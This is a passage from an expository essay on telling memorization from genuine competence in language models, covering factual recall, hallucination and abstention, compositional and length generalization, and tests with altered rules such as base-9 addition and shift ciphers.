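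However, the drops may have occurred because some of the added clauses were relevant to the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, and accuracy again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117 of 945. On those 117, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which could be due to chance. Many of the rejected clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as one saying that some of a player's three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers".

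With only 117 questions, the rerun could have missed a drop of a few points. A language model also chose the clauses, and it may have kept ones that are easy for language models to ignore. Even so, the rerun makes it doubtful that these models simply use every number in a problem. They could still use a shortcut that irrelevant clauses don't expose, such as a method that works only for problems with a few steps.

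## Factual questions, where remembering is the competence

If a network stored the answer to a sum, that counts against the claim that it can add. But storing the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is no mark against it, because that answer has to be remembered. Canberra is the capital because Australian politicians chose the site in 1908, and no one could work that out from the country's size or climate, or from the capitals of other countries.

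A network could guess a country's capital by naming its largest city. This works for France, Japan and Egypt, but for Australia it gives Sydney instead of Canberra. For capitals, the rule is the shortcut, and only a network that has stored the answer will reliably get it right.

Because remembering is the competence here, it is more useful to ask whether the network recalls the fact reliably or has matched a string of words that happened to fit than to ask whether it is memorizing or competent. A network that has stored only the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" can complete that sentence, but it may fail when asked which city the Australian parliament sits in. A network with reliable recall can do both. Unlike a memorized sum, a recalled fact helps with other questions, but only those that depend on it.

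### Whose success is it?

One could object that recall only preserves someone else's success. Other people established that Canberra is Australia's capital and wrote it down, and the network passes it on, much as Block's tape machine passed on its programmers' puns. Jennifer Lackey has raised a similar objection about people who learn things by being told.

The objection is right that the network deserves no credit for discovering the fact. But answering a question about the fact is a separate task, and networks can differ in how well they do it. Suppose two networks train on the same text, and one can then name the capital however the question is worded, while the other can only complete the original sentence. The text can't explain this difference, because both networks trained on it. The objection is strongest when a network copies its source word for word, because the source then explains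 nearly all of the output.

Whether a recalled answer is true depends on its sources. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that large training sets contain many factual errors, which models may repeat. A network that reliably recalls a false statement has the same ability as one that reliably recalls a true one, but its answers are wrong. A claim that a network is competent at geography should therefore be conditional on accurate training text, just as a claim that someone can drive assumes a usable road.

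### How a transformer recalls a fact

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, bring together experiments on how language models retrieve facts. They use the word *feature* for a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as a person or a city. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", retrieval goes roughly as follows:

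1. **Recognition.** "Michael" and "Jordan" enter the model as separate tokens. Attention brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP layer combines the two into a feature for the person. Neither name is enough by itself. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan did.
2. **Enrichment.** MLP layers at the same position then add what the model has stored about Jordan. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one set of weights, filters out weak results, and multiplies what remains by a second set. In a simplified picture, a single large weight in the second set connects the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to the feature for being in San Francisco. In real models, features are spread over many neurons and overlap, so the connection is spread out too.
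3. **Extraction.** At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the next word, attention looks back to the position of "Jordan" and copies the information relevant to a sport. Attention layers also contribute some facts of their own while copying.

Two routes lead to "basketball" in this example. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general, including football. The other starts from "Michael Jordan" and raises the score for "basketball" while lowering the scores of competing answers. When Anthropic researchers suppressed either route in a small model, the score for "basketball" fell a lot, but the other route changed much less.

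Distinguishing the two routes helps tell recall from luck. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, without the chat format in which it normally answers questions, and it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". The general route had narrowed the output to sports, but the model had no information for choosing among them. If there were a pickleball player called Michael Batkin, the answer would have been correct by luck. A tester can look for such cases by keeping the sentence and changing the name. If the model names the right sport for many athletes in different sports, the general route alone can't explain its answers.

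### One fact behind many questions

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a precise account of the difference between storing a fact and storing many sentences that state it. She adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's account of *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that guides a system's behaviour although nobody can simply read it off the system. The account sets three conditions:

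- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- A single internal structure, a *causal common factor*, is at work whenever the system answers a question that depends on the same fact.
- The inputs that depend on that fact share some property that brings the structure into play.

Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that the representations only have to be similar, and that language models give similar representations to inputs with similar meanings.

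We can test this account on a model that completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" with "Paris". If one structure produces both answers, altering it should change both, but if the model memorized the two sentences separately, altering what produces one answer should not change the other.

Budding takes her evidence from Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in GPT-J, an early open language model. They disrupted the model's activations, restored them a few at a time, and noted which ones brought back the correct answer. This pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model. They then rewrote the weights of one such layer to associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The edited model mostly gave the new answer to paraphrased questions too, and its answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same.

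Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other layers worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact. The edit also shows only that a model can hold a fact in a form that works across many phrasings. The researchers inserted that fact themselves, and the model may have held the original one differently.

A tester without access to the weights can ask the same question in many ways, including some unlikely to occur in the training text. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested models on ambiguous names such as "Jaguar", which can mean an animal or a car. The models chose the right meaning 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% of the time when the prompt gave few clues. They sometimes failed to apply facts they seemed to have stored. Some of these failures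 are problems of interpretation rather than recall, so a paraphrase test should use questions that a person would find clear.

Asking in another language is a harder version of the same test. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and the model then translated the result into the language of the question. It shared more than twice the proportion of features between languages that a smaller model did. This is only indirect evidence about facts, since "large" is the opposite of "small" by meaning alone. A more direct test would be to train a model on an invented fact in French and then ask about it in English, because the model could not have stored a matching English sentence.

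### The reversal curse

A model can recall a fact when a question is reworded but fail when the question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", even though both are about the same relationship.

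The gap could have arisen because the internet has much more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother, so Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented statements, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Yet a model can usually reverse such a statement if it appears in the prompt. So the models can make the inference, but training on a fact in one direction doesn't enable them to recall it in the other.

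The way models recall facts may explain this. If the model adds facts at the position of the subject, then training on sentences about Tom Cruise builds connections from the feature for Cruise to the feature for his mother. These connections do nothing when the prompt begins with her name, so the model needs separate ones to get from her to him.

Later work supports this explanation. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and text with the word order reversed, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) had a model write out what followed from the training statements, including their reversals, and added the results to the training data. Both remedies train the model on the fact in both directions, so neither shows that a model trained in only one direction can answer questions in the other.

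The reversal curse is consistent with factual recall, but a claim about recall has to specify which way the questions run. A model that can name a celebrity's mother may usually fail to name the celebrity when given the mother.

### Using a fact to reach another

Someone who remembers a fact can combine it with others. We can test this by asking a question that needs two facts unlikely to appear together in the training text. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas active at an intermediate stage, followed by features for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the output changed to "Sacramento". This suggests that the model combined two facts instead of recalling a stored answer to that question.

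The replacement is better evidence than the correct answer, because a stored answer to the original question would not have changed to the capital of California. However, the researchers also found connections leading directly from Dallas to Austin, which could reflect how often the two names occur together. The model used the intermediate step but may not have relied on it alone. Dallas is also an easy test, since most texts that mention it relate to Texas. A small town with few ties to its state capital would be a stricter one.

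### Removing the weights that few inputs use

If recalling a fact were the same as reciting a string, damaging one ability should damage the other equally. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant experiment.

The *loss* is the measure of error that training reduces. If a small change to some combination of weights raises the loss sharply, the loss has high *curvature* in that direction. Weights that the network uses for many inputs have high curvature on average over a large sample of text. Weights that it uses only for a single memorized passage may have high curvature for that passage, but hardly any on average. Removing the weight components with the lowest average curvature should therefore harm recitation most.

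Merullo and colleagues did this in three layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Before the change, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, and afterwards only 3.4%. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on different kinds of task. The model has to supply the fact itself in closed-book questions, while the prompt for open-book questions includes a text that contains it.

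| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The open-book results serve as a control. They show that the model could still understand questions and find answers in a text, so what it had partly lost was access to stored facts. But it kept most of that access while losing nearly all of its ability to recite, which suggests that most recall doesn't depend on the weights needed for recitation. How often a fact occurs in text also seems to matter. Accuracy changed by only a few points on some of the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell 78% from its original level on the chief executives of companies, which were among the rarest.

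Two things limit what we can conclude from this. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers partly by how well the removal suppressed recitation, so recitation was bound to suffer badly. Mathematics also suffered more than factual recall. After the removal, the model wrote out the correct steps for a problem about sheep but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized its sums or calculated them with specialized weights that few other tasks use. Harm from the removal therefore shows that a task depends on narrowly used weights, but not that those weights hold memorized answers.

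### Why some errors are unavoidable for a model that always answers

Reliable recall also includes not answering when there is nothing to recall. Language models often *hallucinate* instead, producing plausible falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues give a statistical argument for why.

Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's from another's. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. The *singleton rate* is then 20%. Alan Turing used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of the questions will be about someone whose birthday was not in the training text. A model that always names a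 date will get nearly all of these wrong, because a guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The theorem that Kalai and colleagues prove is more exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and m is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is zero if the answers that the model gives a probability above 1/m appear as often in its output as in the training text. In the example, 2/m is about 0.005 and the term with N is about 0.015, so a calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time, even if every training statement were true.

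The theorem applies to *base models*, which have learned to imitate text but have had no further training as assistants. Kalai and colleagues argue that such models tend to be well calibrated because the standard training objective rewards calibration. The bound also applies only to facts without a pattern. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala point out that few article titles are likely to appear only once in a large training set, so there is no statistical reason that a model must invent references.

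Some systems can still avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program will never hallucinate if it looks up questions in a database and outputs "I don't know" when it finds nothing. The bound doesn't apply to this program because it isn't calibrated in their sense.

### Abstaining as part of the competence

Suppose two models have each stored 80 of the 100 birthdays on a test. The first guesses the remaining 20, and the second answers "I don't know". If the test gives one point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise, the first model scores 80.05 on average and the second scores 80. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train models to do well on those tests have a reason to encourage guessing.

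Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The abstainer still gets 80, while the guesser's expected score is about −99.

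The guesser's 80 correct answers still came from recall, so they are as apt as the abstainer's. But a user given a date by the guesser can't tell whether the model recalled it or made it up, and about one in five of its dates is wrong, while all of the abstainer's are right. If success means giving correct dates without giving false ones, only the abstainer is competent over all 100 questions. Sosa similarly notes that an archer who hunts can be good or bad at choosing which shots to take, as well as at taking them.

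A model can only abstain selectively if something in it separates the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. Anthropic found such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known entities, which suppress the default features so that the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to name his sport. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess. They had to change the features far beyond their usual strength to get such effects, so this is probably only part of the mechanism.

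The mechanism responds to familiar names, whether or not the model has stored the particular fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated some of the features for known entities, and suppressing these features eventually made the model decline to answer.

A test of abstention that uses only invented names is too easy, because a model can pass by declining whenever a name is unfamiliar. The test should also include obscure questions about famous people. It also needs questions the model can answer, because otherwise a model could pass by always outputting "I don't know".

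## Testing with new combinations and longer problems

When a task requires recall, a tester checks whether the network can retrieve what was in its training data. If the task follows a rule, as addition does, the tester tries the network on cases that weren't in that data, and what a correct answer shows depends on how those cases differ from the training cases.

### Ways of holding out cases

The usual test holds out a random share of the examples from training. Suppose a network trains on a random 90% of two-digit sums, and 23 + 34 is not among them. The network has probably stored 22 + 34 = 56 and 24 + 34 = 58, so it could get the correct answer, 57, by taking their midpoint. Estimating an answer from the known answers around it is called *interpolation*. A network that interpolates will do very well on a random held-out test without having any procedure for adding, so the test rules out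 little besides pure storage.

To separate a rule from interpolation, the tester has to leave out whole regions, so that the test cases have no close neighbours in training. There are three common ways to do this:

- **By combination.** Training includes all the parts of a test problem, but never together. For example, a network might train on every number from 10 to 99 but on no pair in which both numbers are above 50. The closest pair it could have stored to 80 + 90 is then 50 + 90, whose sum is 30 too low.
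- **By length.** *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains networks to add binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers with 20 to 60. An answer counts only if every digit is right and the network stops in the right place.
- **By structure.** The test problems are no longer than the training problems, but their steps depend on one another in new ways. A network could train on four-digit sums in which no carry causes another, then get 4,445 + 5,555, where each carry causes the next.

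Combinations of words are harder to compare than numbers. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes two scores for this, each from 0 to 1. *Atom divergence* is how much the parts differ between the training and test data, and *compound divergence* is how much their combinations differ. A good split has high compound divergence but low atom divergence, since otherwise a network might fail only because a word was missing from its training data.

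All three kinds of split produce out-of-distribution tests, but only relative to a known training set. A ten-digit sum is out of distribution for a network trained on two-digit sums. If a language model's training text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the same sum is out of distribution for it. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) add in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* that most problems can be broken down in several ways, and that a model may have memorized some of the pieces. A problem that looks long and new may therefore require only a few new steps.

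### Systematicity

The interest in new combinations owes much to a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. We don't find people who can understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this *systematicity*. It is easy to explain if thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are, because whatever can build one of these thoughts can build the other from the same parts. But they argued that a neural network could just as well have one ability without the other. They concluded that networks can't explain systematicity unless they merely implement a system of symbols and rules.

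Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about explanation. They complained that nothing about networks *guarantees* systematicity, so a network trained to be systematic doesn't refute their argument. Experimenters have mostly asked the easier question of whether networks become systematic when they learn from examples.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni released SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands that a network has to translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. On a random held-out test, the networks got more than 99% right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on many combinations of the other verbs, but on "jump" only by itself. On new commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best network got about 1% right. On commands that required longer sequences of actions than those in training,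 the best result was about 21%, so the near-perfect score on the random test was almost no evidence that a network could handle new combinations or longer sequences.

SCAN is no longer very useful for testing large language models. According to *ORDER* (2026), the models largely succeed on it because its rules appear in their training text. *ORDER* instead uses coloured shapes that interact according to an invented physics, which no training text contains.

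In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a transformer could be about as systematic as people. They used *meta-learning*, which means training a network on many small learning problems instead of one large one. In each problem, made-up words had new meanings, and the network had to use a few examples to interpret new combinations of them. Memorizing the meanings was useless because they changed with every problem. In one test, people worked out the meanings of words like "dax" and "fep" from 14 examples. They got about 81% of the new combinations right, and the network did about as well and made some of the same kinds of mistake. The network made almost no errors on SCAN's "jump" test, but it failed SCAN's length test completely.

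Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. One can object that the network had practised this skill on a huge number of problems, and that the test problems were new but of the same kind. If we treat each whole problem as one example, it was a random held-out test. Nothing about the network's design made it systematic, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's original complaint still applies. But people may also become systematic through practice, and as Block pointed out, how a machine got a general ability doesn't make the ability less general. The result is good evidence that the network has a competence at combining newly defined words in problems of this kind, though the length test shows one limit of that competence. It is weak evidence that networks trained in the ordinary way will have the same competence.

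### A perfect score that hid a failure

The scoring method can hide such a limit. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths reported that meta-learning had enabled a recurrent network to learn simple artificial languages from a few examples, about as well as a program that searches for explicit rules. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, such as AAABBB. McCoy and Griffiths scored the network on the 25 most common strings in each language.

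Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, repeated the training and tested every length up to 1,000 As. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the 25 most common strings. It ended strings in the right place up to 38 As, but always stopped too early on longer ones, by a margin that grew with length. Training on 100,000 strings with up to 37 As raised this limit only to 45 As. Networks of this design can count, so the design did not cause the failure.

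The original score didn't reflect this because long strings are rare. In this language, each extra A makes a string two-thirds as likely, so only about 1 string in 5 million has more than 38 As. The score is reasonable evidence that the network handles typical strings, but not that it has learned the rule, which covers every length. Still, the network got from 16 As to 38, which it couldn't have done with stored strings alone.

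### Long multiplication

Multiplying long numbers requires many simple steps, which makes it a natural test of combination. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and that its accuracy fell to almost zero for larger numbers. They also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million products of numbers with up to four digits. It was nearly perfect on randomly held-out problems of the same sizes but did very badly on larger ones. Training it to write out its steps didn't fix this. Continuing to train it long after it had fitted the training data didn't help either, though networks do learn to generalize that late in some other tasks.

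Dziri and colleagues argue that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of following a general method. They broke each calculation into steps and searched the training data for the same chains of steps. Those chains appeared much more often for problems the models got right than for problems they got wrong. The written steps also sometimes had little to do with the answer. When the models correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size they hadn't trained on, 82.3% of the solutions contained at least one error in the steps.

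The evidence about fragments is correlational, and Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations. Using familiar fragments also doesn't show incompetence by itself, because people who do long multiplication rely on memorized one-digit products. General competence requires combining the fragments in arrangements the model hasn't seen, and the failures on larger numbers suggest that these models couldn't do that.

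But these failures don't show that transformers in general can't learn to multiply. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) explains that the task is hard because each digit of a product depends on the digits at that position and all positions to its right in both numbers, as well as on the carries. Small changes can make multiplication much easier to learn. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports on small transformers trained to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out steps. A model got 89% of the products exactly right when there was a space between the digits, compared with 1% without the spaces.

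### How small errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that networks are bound to fail on long problems. Suppose a network gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and the network never recovers from an error. It then completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

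So a network can have the right rule, apply it correctly 99 times out of 100, and still fail almost every 500-step problem. Such a failure shows that the network is not competent to solve 500-step problems, but it doesn't show that the rule is missing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

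H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step must be correct and errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of solving a 69-step problem. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of solving a 693-step problem. A small gain in accuracy on single steps can therefore look like a new ability on long problems.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution by itself, using a task that required no planning and no knowledge from training. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but within 15 turns Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested first, was getting less than half of the totals right. Errors also became more frequent as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was false. When the researchers inserted wrong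 totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. This didn't happen with models trained to reason in writing before answering. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432.

A different formula fits the accuracy of recent models better. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that attention picks up a little irrelevant information from every token, and that the output goes wrong when these small errors add up past a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

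accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the problem. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, and 22% at length 200. A model that applies the right procedure with a little noise can thus look fully competent on short problems and then seem to collapse.

The formula fitted nearly all the results from eight tasks and three models, but it failed for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they told it to work digit by digit in a fixed way, its accuracy fitted the formula. The way accuracy falls as problems get longer can therefore suggest whether a model applies one procedure throughout, although a good fit doesn't prove that it does.

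Testers shouldn't attribute every failure on long problems to compounding errors, because they can often check whether compounding is enough to explain the failures. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a small model on the separate steps of multiplying a long number by a single digit. It reached at least 99% accuracy on each kind of step, but after further training on whole problems it got only 42.1% of them right. A five-digit number requires roughly 30 steps in their method, so 99% accuracy per step would give correct answers to about 74% of problems (0.99³⁰). Compounding at the measured rates therefore explains less than half of the failures. The rest must have arisen when the model combined the steps, unless the later training had made it worse at the steps.

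### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument over failures on long problems began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

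Each model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, but the study counted models as failing these versions. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that models cut their answers short because the full list of moves was too long, and quoted an output that gave this reason for stopping. In a small preliminary test, Lawsen asked instead for a program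 that prints the moves for 15 disks, and several models wrote correct ones.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that most of the models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, long before they reached their output limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation about length directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, and had much more trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, so the size of a puzzle is evidently a poor measure of its difficulty.

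The correct programs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, and a model may have memorized one. Results from models that were given the method are more useful. Raju and Netrapalli supplied a simple rule for each move and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still fell with length, following their noise curve. This suggests that much of the collapse came from errors in carrying out a known method.

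One of Apple's observations fits that explanation less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the solution for 10, so a model that applied one rule with a constant error rate should have got equally far in both. The model may have had the rule but applied it inconsistently.

### Newer results on length and depth

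Some failures on long problems depend on details of training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that a larger model or more training examples often doesn't help. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show mathematically that lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers at first got better at handling inputs longer than their training examples, then got worse as training continued. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, greatly reduced the decline. A failure on long inputs may therefore reflect when training stopped, and is weak evidence of what another network of the same design could learn.

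Koplow and colleagues built a test for large language models that avoids the problem of unknown training data. A random hidden formula combines many terms, each depending on three of 12 variables. The model gets the first terms and 32 rows of data, and has to find the next term. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right less than 0.5% of the time. Because the formulas are random, the model is extremely unlikely to have seen them. It also can't find the next term without using both the earlier terms and the data.

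OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 are two strong models from 2026. Given 15 earlier terms, Sol was right 10 times out of 10 and Opus 6 times out of 10. Given 127, each was right 3 times out of 100. But when the models could write and run programs, again with 127 earlier terms, Sol was right 50 times out of 50 and Opus 49.

Compounding errors could explain much of this. With 127 earlier terms, a solver without a computer has to work out about 2,000 values, because about half the terms matter in each of the 32 rows. Even with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have only a 13% chance of getting them all right. The programs also show that the models could specify a method that works at this depth for a problem whose answer they couldn't have memorized.

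A further experiment tested whether two smaller models could carry out the method without running code. Both models first solved one step by running a program, and the researchers then turned off the ability to run code. Although the successful program was still in the prompt, both models did no better than chance on the next step. We should therefore credit their earlier successes to the model and its software together, as we would when a model does sums with a calculator.

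## Testing with altered rules

A tester can also change the rules of a task, which stay the same when the test uses new combinations or longer problems. Someone who adds by carrying whenever a column reaches ten can switch to carrying at nine, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. A network that has only stored base-ten sums has no procedure to adjust. Changing a rule alters a question more than new names and numbers do, because it also changes the right method.

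### Eleven tasks in two versions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on altered versions of 11 tasks. They treat a task as answering a question under a set of conditions. When adding two numbers, for example, the question is the pair of numbers, and the conditions include the base. They changed the conditions, whereas ordinary tests vary the question. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well on the usual and altered versions if both are equally hard.

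In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the right-hand column, 7 + 2, gives 0 and a carry of 1. The next column is then 1 + 2 + 6, which is also nine, so the answer is 100. A model that answers 89 when asked to add in base 9 is still using base 10.

A wrong answer may only mean that the model missed the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *comprehension check*, an easier question whose answer also depends on the altered rule. For base 9, they asked which whole number follows a given one. For example, 28 is followed by 30.

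They tested four models from 2023. The table shows the accuracy of the strongest, GPT-4, on six of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base ten | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
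| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Locating objects from compass directions | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three numbers must match | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

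The chess score is close to what guessing would give, since half of the openings were legal. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual rules. But some of the ability seems to have carried over, because most scores on the changed versions were above chance, and models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the changed one too.

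The changed version may also be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. But difficulty doesn't explain the differences between bases very well. GPT-4 got 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, which programmers often use, but only 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9, even though these are closer to ten. Similarly, Google's PaLM-2 located objects better with north and south swapped than on an ordinary map, perhaps because some plotting software measures height downwards from the top of the image.

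Success on a changed version also has more than one explanation. A model could convert 27 and 62 from base 9 to base 10, which gives 25 and 56, add them to get 81, and convert that back to 100. It would then be reliable in base 9 without having a procedure for adding in it directly. The conversion is much easier in some of the other tasks. If a tester makes a logic problem absurd by replacing "dogs" with "headphones", a model can swap the word back and solve the familiar version.

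### Common tasks and probable answers

The results for bases 8 and 16 suggest that accuracy depends on how familiar a task is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding means moving each letter back, and the method is the same for all 25 possible shifts.

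Some shifts are much more common in text than others. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious example for explaining the idea. McCoy and colleagues confirmed in a large sample of web text that these three were the most common, and predicted that models would do best on them.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences whose letters had been shifted by 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. For every other shift, including 2, it got less than 3% right. For example, it decoded one sentence with a shift of 12, about something that wasn't planned from the beginning, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A general method for moving letters back by 1 and by 3 would also work for 2, so GPT-4 wasn't using one for the common shifts.

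A comparison of sorting tasks supports the same explanation. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. For lists of numbers, where both directions are common, it sorted 82% correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order, so reversing an order is evidently not hard in itself.

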